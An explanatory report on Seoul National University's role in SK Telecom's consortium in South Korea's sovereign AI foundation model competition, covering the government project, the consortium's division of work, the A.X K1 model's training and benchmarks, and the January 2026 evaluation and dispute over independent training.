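# Seoul National University's role in SK Telecom's sovereign AI consortium

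## The government project and SK Telecom's consortium

South Korea's independent AI foundation model project is a state-run competition in which teams of companies and universities build large AI models, with the government supporting fewer teams at each stage. A foundation model is a large model trained on broad data that others can adapt to many uses, from chatbots to call-centre software. The Ministry of Science and ICT opened the competition in June 2025 and chose five teams that August. SK Telecom, the country's largest mobile operator, leads one of the teams, which includes Seoul National University (SNU). English-language sources also call the project proprietary, sovereign or national.

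### Purpose and support

The ministry said it was worried about dependence on foreign technology. When applications opened on 20 June 2025, Song Sanghoon, the official in charge, spoke of securing Korea's technological sovereignty and of an ecosystem in which other Korean firms could grow, according to Asia Economy's *Korean-Style ChatGPT in the Works*. In January 2026, the ministry listed four kinds of dependence on global models that it wanted to reduce (technological, cultural, economic and security), according to the summary in MLex's *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage advance* (2026).

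The goal was to reach at least 95 percent of the performance of global models released within the previous six months, so the target rises whenever a foreign laboratory releases a better model. The goal is also less strict than it appears, because each team set its own target models. At a January 2026 briefing, which Inven Global's *LG AI Tops Korea’s Sovereign AI Project* (2026) reproduces in full, Second Vice Minister Ryu Je-myung said that some teams had reached 100 percent or more of their target models' performance, but in the same answer he conceded a gap to the top models.

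Most of the money goes on graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips used to train models. A joint ministry plan from April 2025, 관계부처 합동's *‘국가 AI역량 강화방안’ 후속조치* (2025), set aside 157.6 billion won to lease 2,000 GPUs from private owners for the project, then under the working name WBL ("World Best LLM"). The June call offered each team 500 GPUs at first and more than 1,000 if it passed the evaluations, along with money for data and up to 2 billion won a year towards the cost of researchers recruited from abroad.

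The data budget was more definite by the time of the selection. The ministry would spend 10 billion won on datasets for all five teams and 20 billion won on broadcast video, and would give each team 2.8 billion won to build its own datasets, according to Asia Economy's *High Scores for In-House Model Development and Open Source Policies*. With the leasing budget, that comes to roughly the 200 billion won total that The Korea Times (2025) gave in *5 consortia selected to carry out Korea's national AI foundation model project*, or about $136 million at the exchange rate the newspaper used that December.

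SK Telecom's team initially got much less of this support than the headline sum suggests. SK Telecom and Naver Cloud had won a separate tender to supply the leased GPUs, so the ministry gave their teams none until the second half of 2026. Only Upstage's team asked for the recruitment money, which left SK Telecom's consortium with only the data support. In Asia Economy's *Interview: Taeyoon Kim, Head of Foundation Model at SK Telecom*, Kim, who heads the company's foundation model work and leads the consortium, put the cost of GPUs at as much as 100 million won a day. The consortium planned to use the company's Titan cluster of 1,500 Nvidia A100 chips and a newer cluster of H100s. Government chips became available to the team only in August 2026, when the ministry raised its support from around 768 to about 1,000 of Nvidia's later B200s per team (Lee, 2026, *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage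 survive next cut*).

To receive support, applicants had to explain how they would widen public access to AI. The ministry favoured teams that would let other companies use their models commercially. Every team also had to include undergraduate or graduate students, which gave companies a reason to bring in a university beyond the research it might do.

### What counts as an independent model

A language model is essentially a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters. They start out close to random, and training adjusts them little by little so that the model gets better at predicting the next token, which is a piece of text, often part of a word. The project calls for training "from scratch", which means starting from newly initialised weights. It is far cheaper to download weights that somebody else has already trained and continue from there, a method known as continual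 pre-training.

Ryu stated the rule most clearly in January 2026, when explaining why the ministry had excluded Naver Cloud. A team must initialise the weights and then form and optimise them through its own training. Naver Cloud had used the weights of an existing open model for its video and audio encoders, the components that turn pictures and sound into numbers a language model can process. Developers commonly use outside encoders, and Ryu objected only because Naver Cloud had not trained the weights further. Teams may still draw on open-source work, which Ryu encouraged. Ryu also promised more specific standards for later rounds, with scores that depend on how much of the training a team did itself. The teams had therefore built their first models under a looser rule.

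SK Telecom trained its earlier model A.X 3.1, which has 34 billion parameters, from scratch. It built A.X 4.0, which has 72 billion, by continuing to train an existing model. Asia Economy's *SKT Releases Proprietary LLM 'A.X 3.1' as Open Source* gives both sizes. On KMMLU, a test of Korean-language knowledge, A.X 3.1 reached 88 percent of A.X 4.0's performance, according to Financial News' *SKT unveils independently developed 'A.X 3.1'* (2025).

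Kim chose to build a model from scratch for the government project and planned to make it at least ten times the size of the A.X 3 series. At that scale, using every parameter for every token takes a great deal of computation. In *Executive Column: Proprietary AI Foundation Model*, Yang Seung-hyun, SK Telecom's chief technology officer, named the usual solution, a mixture-of-experts model. Developers of such a model split much of the network into many sub-networks, called "experts", and a small routing component picks a few of them for each token. The total number of parameters determines how much memory the model needs, while the number active for any one token determines how much computation that token requires. A hypothetical model with 500 billion total parameters and 30 billion active ones would need enough memory for all 500 billion, but would use about as much computation per token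 as a 30-billion-parameter model.

After the main training, called pre-training, developers put a model through post-training, in which it learns to follow instructions and reason through problems. Some models offer a thinking mode, in which they write out their reasoning before answering, and a non-thinking mode, in which they answer at once. A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions for comparing models. A multimodal model handles images, speech or video as well as text, and SK Telecom uses "omnimodal" for a single model that handles all of them. Nearly all current language models share a basic design, the transformer, and SK Telecom's long-term plan includes research on a successor to it. A technical report is the developer's own account of how it built and tested a model. The evaluators in this competition relied on technical reports to check whether teams had trained their own weights.

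### Elimination in stages

Fifteen groups applied. The ministry cut them to ten on paper and to five after presentations, as told in Inven Global's *Naver Cloud, UpStage, SK Telecom, NC AI and LG AI Research*. The winners, announced on 4 August 2025, were teams led by these companies:

- Naver Cloud, part of the country's main search portal
- Upstage, a start-up that makes the Solar language models
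- SK Telecom
- NC AI, which planned a model of 200 billion parameters
- LG AI Research, the LG group's laboratory

The losing entrants included Kakao, KT, Motif Technologies, Konan Technology and KAIST, the national science and technology university. KAIST had entered its own team while one of its professors was on SK Telecom's.

The ministry originally planned to hold a stage evaluation every six months, starting at the end of December 2025, and to drop one team each time until two remained. Under the June call, evaluations would combine public and expert contests, benchmarks (including tests of Korean and of safety) and a count of the derivative models that others had built on each team's work. By the second evaluation, the criteria had become 40 points for benchmarks, 35 for expert judgement and 25 for users.

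The Korea Times (2025) reported in November that the ministry had already postponed the first evaluation to January 2026 because some teams could not get their leased GPUs to run at full specification. Those GPUs came from SK Telecom and Naver Cloud, two of the competitors. The newspaper also reported that the two finalists would be chosen in the first half of 2027.

The January evaluation removed two teams instead of the planned one. The ministry opened an extra call for applications, which DigitalToday reported would run until 12 February, and gave the empty place to Motif Technologies. According to DigitalToday, Motif's development period was February to July, a month later than the other teams', and the ministry set the second evaluation for early August. That evaluation reduced the field to three teams, including SK Telecom's.

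The end date has moved both earlier and later. In January 2026, Ryu expected the final two to be chosen by the end of that year, with support continuing through 2027. By October, the date was February 2027, according to *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project* (Lee, 2026). In between, the government was reviewing whether to hold the final round at all, according to *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint* (Nam, 2026), although Science Minister Bae Kyung-hoon said the project would go on.

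It is now less clear what the two finalists will win. The ministry plans a separate programme for top-tier "frontier" models, to begin in March 2027 with about 4.7 trillion won of public investment, more than twenty times the original project's budget. Reports of a single press meeting on 2 October differ on what happens to the older project. 이 (2026), in *독파모 끝까지 간다…"프론티어 AI 사업 별도 추진"*, wrote for ZDNet Korea that GPU and other support for the final two would continue as planned. But 안 (2026), in *류제명 2차관 "독파모 계속될 것⋯프론티어AI도 새롭게 추진"*, wrote for iNews24 that the ministry was still weighing whether to support the two in the same way or differently. The iNews24 report is the better guide because it prints Ryu's own answers. Ryu also said that companies outside the project must have a fair chance at the frontier money, with perhaps some incentive for the finalists.

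### The consortium and its division of work

SK Telecom announced its partners in July 2025 and described them more fully after the selection, in *SKT Consortium Selected for MSIT Project*. The company leads the core research and supplies the computing. Published descriptions of the other members' assignments range from quite specific to almost nonexistent.

Krafton, the game company, leads the architecture design for next-generation multimodal models and research on their learning algorithms, according to Venture Square's *Krafton and SK Telecom Select an Elite Team*. It also develops AI for games, such as computer-controlled characters and story engines. Krafton and SK Telecom had already worked together on a post-training technique, which they applied to three open-source 7-billion-parameter reasoning models.

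Rebellions designs neural processing units (NPUs), chips specialised for running trained models. Its task is to make the consortium's AI services fast and energy-efficient on this Korean-designed hardware. Liner contributes its experience of running a search and knowledge agent that, by Kim's count, has 10 million users.

SK Telecom's announcement gave a specialism for each of the remaining two companies but did not assign either of them a part of the model. 42dot works on AI for vehicles and mobility, and SelectStar works on the reliability of training data.

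SK Telecom added two companies to the consortium shortly before the second evaluation, according to the July 2026 article *독파모 2차전 앞두고 막판 분주…'산업 활용성'에 총력* (서, 2026). SK AX, an SK Telecom affiliate, looks for industrial uses and tests the model on site, and Technomatrix works on deploying and running models in manufacturing. More than 20 organisations outside the consortium, including the chipmaker SK hynix, had signed letters of intent to try the model by the time of Yang's column.

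SK Telecom promised "core technological research" with experts from three universities but did not divide that research among them. Professor Lee Kimin is KAIST's participant in the August 2025 list, and a second KAIST professor, Seo Minjoon, joined in January 2026. Two professors at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, Lee Kangwook and Dimitris Papailiopoulos, are key researchers, though their university is not a member. Lee Kangwook also heads Krafton's deep learning division, so part of the Wisconsin contribution may be hard to tell apart from Krafton's.

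The same list includes four SNU professors, more than from any other university. SK Telecom's announcement lists the member as the university, and Financial News wrote of SNU "labs". Only the caption to an SK Telecom image in Asia Economy's interview with Kim identifies the member as the Seoul National University Industry-Academic Cooperation Foundation. That is plausible, since Korean universities normally sign research contracts with companies and the state through such a foundation, which is legally separate from the university. If so, the foundation would be the contracting party, and the professors and their students would do the work.

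## What Seoul National University's researchers have contributed

At least ten SNU professors appear by name in published accounts of the consortium's work. Their research areas are fairly easy to look up, but finding out what they added to either finished model is much harder.

The four Seoul National University researchers on SK Telecom's August 2025 list are Kim Gunhee, Yoon Sungroh, Hwang Seungwon and Do Jaeyoung. In January 2026 the consortium added Seo Insuk's lab in the Department of Mathematical Sciences, according to SK Telecom's *SKT Consortium Advances to Phase 2 of Sovereign AI Foundation Model Project*. Yu Youngjae had joined by June 2026, when SK Telecom chose Seo, Yu and Yoon to give three public lectures on the research behind its second model, A.X K2.

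| Professor | Field | Named by | Stated task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim Gunhee | Computer science, mainly multimodal AI | August 2025 | Multimodal research with SK Telecom |
| Yoon Sungroh | Electrical and computer engineering | August 2025 | Preliminary research |
| Hwang Seungwon | Computer science, mainly language processing | August 2025 | No individual task |
| Do Jaeyoung | Electrical and computer engineering | August 2025 | No individual task |
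| Seo Insuk | Mathematics, mainly probability | January 2026 | Preliminary research; problems and expertise for mathematical work with A.X K2 |
| Yu Youngjae | Computer science | June 2026 | Preliminary research |

박 (2026) wrote in the ZDNet Korea article *SKT, 독파모 선행연구 기반 세미나 열어* that the three lecturers represented the people responsible for "preliminary research" in SK Telecom's team. In a company laboratory, the term usually means exploratory work done before product development, and the results may or may not be used in a later product.

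Hwang and Do have the least visible role. Neither was among the reported speakers at the consortium's workshop or lectures, or among the professors at a mathematics meeting in October 2026. That meeting brought in four more SNU professors: Hong Youngjoon, Lee Dabeen, Oh Byeong-kweon and Byun Sung-soo. SNU's AI Institute, a campus-wide research centre, has no role of its own in accounts of these events, which name only the university, individual professors or their labs.

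### Speech and images

Kim Gunhee's work is the best documented. On 18 November 2025, the consortium held a workshop for AI researchers and students at its "War Room", a workspace in the Seongsu-dong district of Seoul. SNU and KAIST presented the session on preliminary research. Kim covered generating audio with multimodal learning, and KAIST's Lee Kimin covered action models, which extend language models from writing text to taking actions. Only the topics are on record, in Asia Business Daily's *Krafton and SK Telecom Successfully Conclude "Foundation Model Tech Workshop"* (2025). It is unclear whether Kim's lab did the work for the project or presented earlier results.

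Kim wrote at more length in a January 2026 column for SK Telecom's website. A.X K1, the consortium's first model, handled only text, and *[Column] “A.X K1” to Evolve into Omni-modal, for Sovereign AI* discusses how it could become omnimodal. In its introduction to the column, SK Telecom calls Kim's team "a consistent collaborator" on multimodal research.

Sound brings difficulties that images do not. In a text chat the user and the model take turns, but in a spoken conversation both can talk at once. People interrupt each other and give short signals such as "um" or "right", called backchannels, and the other speaker adjusts while talking. Spoken answers also have to be shorter, because a bulleted list that is easy to skim on a screen soon becomes hard to follow when read aloud. Users can also make requests that have no equivalent in text, such as asking the model to answer with emotion,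 as if singing, or in a child's voice.

Developers first tackled this with a cascade, in which a speech recogniser turned the user's voice into text, an ordinary language model wrote a reply, and a synthesiser read it aloud. The conversions caused delays, and turning speech into text lost the speaker's emotion, breathing, volume and pace, so the language model received only the words. Newer systems use a single model that takes in sound directly. Kim's example is OmniVinci, an open-source model that Nvidia built by training a language model to represent sound, images and text in a common space of meanings.

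Kim concludes from this that the quality of an omnimodal model now depends mainly on the quality of the language model it is built from. Developers usually take a strong pre-trained language model and fine-tune it (train it further) on images, speech and other data. On this view, A.X K1 was the first stage of the work, and Kim's speciality belongs to the fine-tuning stage that follows.

The reasoning is plausible, but Kim had a stake in the project and offered no experiment with A.X K1 to support it. The applications in the column are also expectations: game characters for Krafton, in-car AI for 42dot, and voice dialogue in SK Telecom's assistant A. ("A-dot"), which has over ten million subscribers.

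Kim also appeals to sovereignty. Most national, public and industrial data is unstructured and comes in many formats, so a country needs a model that can process all of them to use the data without depending on an outside platform. This is a good reason for Korea to control the model it uses, but a weaker reason to train one from scratch, since an open foreign model running on Korean servers would also keep the data in the country.

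The ministry's rules gave the consortium a more immediate reason to want this expertise. If SK Telecom had attached other developers' encoders to A.X K1 without modifying them, it would have risked the same objection that led to Naver Cloud's exclusion.

### Mathematics

Seo Insuk gave the first of the three lectures on 17 June 2026 at SK Telecom's headquarters, to about 200 developers, students and SK group employees. Its title translates as "Mathematical AI: the difference between plausibility and correctness". Seo explained, from a mathematician's point of view, what kind of mathematics AI does and how language models learn it. This difference matters for models trained to predict likely text, because a proof with one false step can look as likely as a sound one. Park connected the lecture to A.X K2 by describing the lecture as an account of how AI learns to reason, but named no method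 or dataset that Seo's lab had supplied.

On 22 October 2026, SK Telecom met professors and researchers from SNU and KAIST to discuss a more concrete task, using A.X K2 in professional mathematical research. 박 (2026) describes the plan in *SKT, 수학 난제에 AI 투입...국내 연구진과 'A.X K2' 고도화*. Seo, along with Lee Joonkyung and Kim Sanghyun of the Korea Institute for Advanced Study, provides problems and specialist knowledge from fields including probability, statistical physics, graph theory and topology. The four newer SNU professors and KAIST's Park Nosung study how to train the model and use it in research.

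SK Telecom wants to build the mathematicians' knowledge into the model and then use it to search for solutions to open problems. It did not announce any solutions. OpenAI and Anthropic had already published mathematical results from their own models, OpenAI earlier that month and Anthropic in August.

SK Telecom expects practice in exact mathematical reasoning to help AI agents, which plan and carry out a series of steps, check whether their plans, intermediate decisions and final answers are sound. In the long run, it envisions recursive self-improvement, in which an AI evaluates its own results and keeps improving on them. Such a model must be able to tell whether an experiment it designed is valid. Skill at proofs may or may not carry over to tasks such as checking the diagnosis of a factory fault, where a proof is rarely possible, and 박 reports no test of whether it does.

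This meeting came too late to affect the version of A.X K2 that SK Telecom released that summer. Edaily's *SKT, 수학 난제 풀어 독파모 추론 성능 높인다...서울대·KAIST와 협업* (2026) places the work in the run-up to the third stage evaluation, which lasts until January 2027. Any measurable effect from SNU's mathematicians is more likely to appear in that evaluation.

### Agents and their use in industry

Yu Youngjae spoke about agents on 23 June. The fullest account is by 안 (2026), in *SKT 독파모 참여 AI 학자들이 말하는 'A.X K2'의 강점은 [현장]*. Yu compared the language model to a brain and said that an agent also needs tools, memory and the ability to act. The agent should recognise the user's goal, plan the work, carry it out, check the outcome and deliver a finished result.

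Yu's argument about safety starts from what happens when a system goes wrong. A badly prepared chatbot might swear at users or make discriminatory remarks, while an agent that controls a real switch could do something irreversible. Yu therefore wanted developers to keep a "human in the loop", meaning a person who reviews the agent's work partway through. Requiring a person to approve every step would cancel out much of the time the agent saves. Review is most justified for actions that are hard to undo, such as payments, deletions or changes to running machinery.

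When asked whether developers still need to fine-tune models for this or whether a good harness is enough, Yu thought that a harness could be enough in areas the model already knows well, but that some harder tasks call for tuning the model itself. A harness is the software around a model that supplies it with tools, memory and instructions. The question matters for the government's whole project because a country that needed only good harnesses could use them with foreign models instead of building its own.

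SK Telecom trained its second model for agent tasks, which made up about 19 percent of the fine-tuning examples listed in its *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026). That fits Yu's view, but other developers were also training their models as agents, so this isn't evidence that SK Telecom got the idea from Yu.

안 makes the most direct claim of SNU involvement in a particular model, writing that Seo, Yu and Yoon were all helping to develop A.X K2 through the consortium. 안 doesn't say which components any of them worked on. It is also unclear how Yu's research relates to the model. 박 had previewed Yu's lecture as being about the basis of the team's multimodal abilities, but the lecture 안 describes was about agents.

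SK Telecom scheduled a lecture by Yoon Sungroh for 1 July on the ecosystem around AI models, including how a finished model can connect with industry and contribute to it. Both articles appeared before that date, so they don't confirm that the lecture took place.

### Credits in the technical reports

SK Telecom's technical reports on the finished models A.X K1 and A.X K2 do not list any of the ten SNU professors as contributors, and the acknowledgements do not mention the university. The *A.X K1 Technical Report* (2026) lists 60 contributors, and the A.X K2 report lists 43, grouped by function: model engineering, data engineering, computing infrastructure, and business and compliance. For A.X K1, SK Telecom thanked the government bodies that funded the work and four named researchers at Krafton who helped with a post-training recipe. For A.X K2, it thanked only the funders.

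The A.X K1 credits are some evidence against a specific contribution from SNU. SK Telecom put the four Krafton researchers in the acknowledgements and left them off the list of 60, which suggests that it kept the list for its own staff and thanked partners separately. If an SNU lab had supplied something as specific as Krafton did, the acknowledgements would have been the natural place to mention it. Seo's absence is expected, because SK Telecom presented the model on 30 December 2025, before Seo's lab joined.

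We can conclude less from the A.X K2 credits, because SK Telecom thanked no partner in them, not even Rebellions. Yet the technical report includes a measurement of the model's energy efficiency on a Rebellions chip. A missing acknowledgement is therefore poor evidence that a partner had no part in the work.

Both lists also omit affiliations. An asterisk marks people who have changed affiliation since the work, ten for A.X K1 and five for A.X K2, but neither list says where they came from or went. A student or junior researcher from an SNU lab could be on either list without a reader knowing. The first report also did not cover everything that went into the model. SK Telecom disclosed the use of a safety dataset called ESSA in A.X K1 only when it published the report on A.X K2.

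The evidence that SNU takes part is also limited. Nearly all of it comes from SK Telecom or Krafton, or from coverage of events they organised. It shows that the professors belong to the team and speak for it, but does not connect any of them to a particular dataset, training method or part of the architecture in either model.

### Multimodal research and text-only models

A further obstacle for Kim Gunhee's research is that A.X K1 and A.X K2 handle only text, so a method for generating speech has no direct use in either.

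In January 2026 SK Telecom originally planned to add images in the project's second phase, so that the model could read and summarise a scanned paper or business document, and to add voice and video from the second half of the year. But SK Telecom still listed the lack of multimodal understanding among the limitations of A.X K2, the consortium's second-phase model. The work Kim described in the column had therefore not reached the main model by then.

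Image research can help a text-only model indirectly. SK Telecom collected training text for A.X K1 by using a vision-language model, which processes pictures and text together, to extract text from a huge collection of PDFs, and it kept the same pipeline for A.X K2. However, the company says it built the vision-language model in-house and does not connect it with Kim's team.

SK Telecom promises in both technical reports that later models will have "native" multimodal capabilities. "Native" usually means that a model learns from images and sound during its main training. Kim described adding these capabilities to a language model that has already finished that training. If SK Telecom means "native" in the usual sense, it will need multimodal research earlier in the next model's development than Kim's column implies.

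### KoBALT

KoBALT, a public test of Korean linguistic knowledge from SNU, appears in both technical reports, but it came from outside the project. Its first author, Hyopil Shin, is an SNU linguist who is not among the ten professors above. Shin and eleven co-authors released it in May 2025, a month before the ministry opened the competition. Two of the co-authors, Sunkyoung Kim and Jinsik Lee, also co-wrote the paper on EXAONE 4.0, a model from LG AI Research, which leads a rival team.

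SK Telecom used KoBALT to measure its models, which any developer could do without collaborating with the university. The test revealed a weakness in A.X K1, which scored 48.8 percent in thinking mode, while the Chinese models DeepSeek-V3.1 and GLM-4.6 scored 59.7 and 59.2. A.X K2 later scored 73.0.

### The next architecture

SNU may contribute to the core design of a later model. In an interview that SK Telecom published on 4 August 2026, Kim Taeyoon, who leads the consortium, said that the successor to A.X K2 would have trillions of parameters. 안 (2026) reports in *SKT 독파모 개발 총괄 "A.X K2, 일하는 AI로 무게중심 옮겨* that the company would also research a next-generation architecture with SNU, KAIST and Krafton. Both existing models are transformers, and their technical reports credit no university with any part of the design. 안 does not report a professor's name, a method or a date for the joint research.

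## A.X K1 and the first stage evaluation

SK Telecom unveiled A.X K1 on 28 December 2025, after about four months of development. It is a mixture-of-experts model with 519 billion parameters, of which 33 billion are active for each token, and was trained on roughly 10 trillion tokens. In its launch announcement, SK Telecom (2025) called it Korea's first "teacher model", meaning it could pass knowledge to smaller models, particularly those with fewer than 70 billion parameters. The company described what each of its five partner companies contributed, mostly in general terms, but listed SNU and KAIST only as consortium members.

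### Size and computing budget

SK Telecom began with the computing it expected to have and worked out how large a model it could train. The plan in the *A.X K1 Technical Report* was to run 1,024 of Nvidia's H200 chips for 75 days, with each chip sustaining 3.84 × 10¹⁴ operations per second. A day has 86,400 seconds, so the total is:

1,024 × 75 × 86,400 × 3.84 × 10¹⁴ ≈ 2.55 × 10²⁴ operations

By a common approximation, training takes six operations per active parameter per token. By that estimate, the fixed compute budget would cover about 13 trillion tokens for a model with 33 billion active parameters, and doubling the active parameters would halve the number of tokens. Only active parameters count towards this limit, which is why the model could have far more than 33 billion parameters in total.

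Yang Hyun-ho, one of the engineers, said in SK Telecom's *[Inside T] Omnimodal Foundation Model Team on Advancing to Phase 2* that the team had calculated that 519 billion parameters was the most efficient configuration for its budget. In the technical report, however, SK Telecom says it prioritized speed in use and the amount of knowledge the model could hold, which made training somewhat less efficient. Another team with the same chips could reasonably have trained a smaller model on more text.

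The chips then ran more slowly than planned. The model is so large that its experts sit on different chips, so each token's data has to travel to the chips that hold its experts. When SK Telecom spread the experts across groups of 32 chips, the network slowed each chip to about 0.95 × 10¹⁴ operations per second. Groups of eight, along with other changes to how the chips shared the work, raised this to 2.61 × 10¹⁴. Less precise arithmetic and a further software improvement raised it to 3.02 × 10¹⁴, about a fifth below the plan. At that speed, 1,024 chips would have completed about 2.0 × 10²⁴ operations in 75 days. SK Telecom therefore moved to 1,536 chips several days into the run and finished pre-training in about 73 days.

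The company obtained all these chips without government support, according to SK Telecom's *SKT 정예팀, A.X K1 기술 보고서 공개* (2026).

SK Telecom pre-trained A.X K1 on 7 trillion tokens of general text, then on 1.66 trillion tokens richer in code, mathematics and academic writing, and finally on 0.6 trillion tokens to train it to handle longer documents. The total is 9.26 trillion tokens, which the company rounds to 10 trillion. According to Yang Hyun-ho, about 30 percent of the data was Korean.

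SK Telecom also built its own tokeniser, the component that cuts text into tokens. It needed an average of 527 tokens per sample of general Korean text, compared with 812 for an OpenAI tokeniser and 906 for that of Qwen3, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Processing fewer tokens takes less computation, which matters for a service with mostly Korean users.

### Think-Fusion

SK Telecom wanted one model with both a thinking and a non-thinking mode. Otherwise it would have had to run two very large models side by side. Developers can fine-tune a single model on both kinds of answer, but the result depends heavily on the proportions, and trying new proportions means training again. SK Telecom's method, Think-Fusion, starts by mixing the weights of two models:

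1. The team takes two copies of the pre-trained model. It fine-tunes one on 4.60 million examples with written-out reasoning and the other on 2.91 million examples with direct answers.
2. It averages the two models weight by weight, multiplying each weight of the reasoning model by 0.8 and the matching weight of the direct-answer model by 0.2.
3. It fine-tunes the averaged model on prompts that each come with both a reasoned answer and a direct one.

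Suppose one weight is 0.50 in the reasoning model and 0.10 in the direct-answer model. The merged weight is 0.8 × 0.50 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.42, and the team calculates every other weight the same way. This works because both models started from the same pre-trained copy, so matching weights still have roughly the same function. Averaging two models that started from different random weights would usually produce nonsense.

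The last step is there because a merged model can confuse its modes. It may reason at length when the user wants a short answer, or fail to mark where its reasoning ends. When the same prompt appears with both kinds of answer, only the mode setting determines which one the model should give.

SK Telecom then used reinforcement learning, in which a model generates answers and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Each answer scored 1 if correct and -1 if wrong, with another point deducted for misusing the reasoning markers.

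SK Telecom thanked Krafton's researchers for this recipe, and Krafton helped set the 0.8 ratio. SK Telecom chose a high ratio to protect the model's ability to solve hard problems. It published no scores for other ratios, so it is hard to know how much the choice mattered.

### Results against two Chinese models

SK Telecom compared A.X K1 with two open Chinese models. DeepSeek-V3.1 has 685 billion parameters, 37 billion of them active, and Zhipu AI's GLM-4.6 has 357 billion, with 32 billion active. These are some of the scores the company reported for thinking mode:

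| Benchmark | Subject | A.X K1 | DeepSeek-V3.1 | GLM-4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME25 | Competition mathematics | 89.8 | 88.4 | 86.0 |
| AIME25-ko | The same questions in Korean | 86.9 | 78.1 | 75.9 |
| IFBench | Following precise instructions | 64.7 | 41.5 | 43.4 |
| LiveCodeBench | Programming, in English | 75.8 | 69.5 | 76.0 |
| τ²-Bench Telecom | Customer service by an agent | 58.1 | 37.4 | 70.5 |
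| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science | 74.0 | 77.9 | 78.0 |
| KoBALT | Korean linguistic knowledge | 48.8 | 59.7 | 59.2 |
| AA-LCR | Reasoning over long documents | 36.0 | 53.3 | 54.3 |

AIME25 has only 30 questions, so A.X K1's lead over DeepSeek-V3.1 is less than half a question. The Korean version is better evidence of an advantage, because both Chinese models scored about ten points lower on it, while A.X K1 scored three points lower.

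A.X K1's advantage lay more in solving mathematics problems posed in Korean than in knowledge of the language. SK Telecom's claim of a distinctive advantage on Korean-language benchmarks in general is too broad. Besides its weak result on KoBALT, A.X K1 trailed both models by three to four points on KMMLU-Pro, which draws on Korea's professional licensing exams.

In its January press release, SK Telecom highlighted A.X K1's coding scores, which were 109 percent of DeepSeek-V3.1's in English and 110 percent in Korean. It did not quote the score of GLM-4.6, a smaller model that did slightly better on the English test. The company also said LiveCodeBench consists of new problems that a model cannot have seen. But the problems it used dated from February to April 2025, months before it trained A.X K1, so they could have been in text collected from the web. The engineers said they had kept benchmark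 data out of training. The same doubt applies to the Chinese models, which were also released after the problems.

A.X K1 did worst on long documents. SK Telecom attributes most of the model's shortfalls to a smaller training budget, which is plausible, but a more specific reason for the long-document scores may be that pre-training stopped at passages of 32,000 tokens, while the model accepts up to 128,000. The amount of training text can't fully explain the weaker scores, since Edaily reported that A.X K2 later did far better after training on fewer tokens.

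In non-thinking mode, A.X K1 trailed both Chinese models on every knowledge and coding benchmark that SK Telecom reported. On short programming tasks in Korean, it scored 75.6, compared with 86.6 and 92.1 for the Chinese models. The heavy weighting towards the reasoning model may have contributed to these lower scores, but nobody can tell without results for other ratios.

### The January 2026 evaluation

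The ministry announced the results of the first stage evaluation on 15 January 2026. It already used the 40-35-25 split between benchmarks, experts and users, and DigitalToday describes how each part worked.

The National Information Society Agency (NIA), a government body, ran a 10-point benchmark that covered mathematics, knowledge, long texts, reliability and safety. Another 20 points came from 13 international benchmarks that every team took. For the last 10 benchmark points, each team took five tests suited to comparing its model with its own target model. Ten outside specialists reviewed the technical reports and training logs. 49 experienced AI users, including heads of start-ups, tried websites that ran on the models and judged how useful and costly they were.

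| Part | Maximum | Highest score | Average of five teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIA benchmark | 10 | 9.2 (SK Telecom and LG AI Research) | Not published |
| Common international benchmarks | 20 | 14.4 (LG AI Research) | Not published |
| Benchmarks for each team's target | 10 | 10.0 (Upstage and LG AI Research) | Not published |
| Experts | 35 | 31.6 (LG AI Research) | 28.56 |
| Users | 25 | 25.0 (LG AI Research) | 20.76 |
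| Total | 100 | 90.2 (LG AI Research) | 79.7 |

*Naver Cloud, NC AI cut from national AI foundation model race* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports the overall average. Subtracting the expert and user averages leaves an average of about 30.4 out of 40 for the benchmarks, compared with LG's 33.6.

SK Telecom's only published score, 9.2, is for a part of the evaluation worth a tenth of the total marks. Ryu said the ministry was withholding the other scores and the rankings to avoid harming the companies. LG AI Research came first and NC AI came last, according to the semiconductor research newsletter SemiAnalysis, so SK Telecom must have finished second, third or fourth.

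NC AI was eliminated because of its low scores. Naver Cloud scored well enough to stay, but the ministry disqualified it over its encoders. Both companies declined to apply for the resulting vacancy.

### The dispute over independence

The dispute had begun soon after the five teams presented their models on 30 December. Ko Seok-hyun, head of the start-up Psionic AI, alleged on the code-sharing site GitHub that Upstage's Solar Open 100B was derived from Zhipu AI's GLM-4.5-Air. DigitalToday reported that Upstage held a public verification session and Ko apologised. By then, critics were also looking for Chinese components in other teams' models.

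The weights of the vision encoder in Naver Cloud's model had a cosine similarity of 99.5 percent with those of Alibaba's Qwen encoders, according to AJP's *Korea's indigenous AI model project faces debate over use of open-source components* (2026). Cosine similarity measures how closely two lists of numbers point in the same direction, and separately trained encoders would almost never come this close. Naver Cloud acknowledged using the Qwen encoder. It compared the encoder to an optic nerve attached to a core it had trained itself, and said it could switch to its own technology.

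The allegation about A.X K1 was weaker. Critics said the model partly resembled a DeepSeek model and that SK Telecom had used DeepSeek-linked inference code, which runs a finished model. SK Telecom replied that the issue concerned only this code and had no bearing on whether it had built the model from scratch. The code was under the Apache 2.0 licence, which allows free reuse with attribution.

This is a good answer about the weights, because running another developer's software does not copy its trained weights. It is less complete about the design, since inference code has to match the structure of the model it runs. SK Telecom's own technical report also describes some of the similarities. A.X K1 uses multi-head latent attention, a DeepSeek technique that reduces the memory a model needs for long texts, and the team took its method of balancing work among the experts from published designs.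 SK Telecom made some design choices of its own, such as simplifying the arrangement of the steps that keep training stable, but it did not invent a new kind of model.

Besides applying the from-scratch rule, the ministry judged independence on policy and ethical grounds. Korea had to be able to develop and operate the model without outside control, and developers had to respect licences and disclose references.

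Training logs are useful evidence of whether a model meets the from-scratch rule. Developers track a model's "loss", which is high when the model gives the correct next token a low probability. A model with random weights assigns almost equal probability to every token in its vocabulary. A.X K1 has 163,840 possible tokens, so its loss should start near ln(163,840), or about 12, and then fall. The loss would normally start much lower if training began with somebody else's trained weights.

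In the briefing that Inven Global reproduced, Ryu said that every team except Naver Cloud had met the requirements on design and training. The experts had criticised how SK Telecom and Upstage mentioned their references, but broadly agreed that this was an ethical shortcoming that did not justify failing them. The Star's *Korea kicks off AI Squid Game in bid to compete with US, China* (2026) also reports that officials saw no grounds to disqualify either team.

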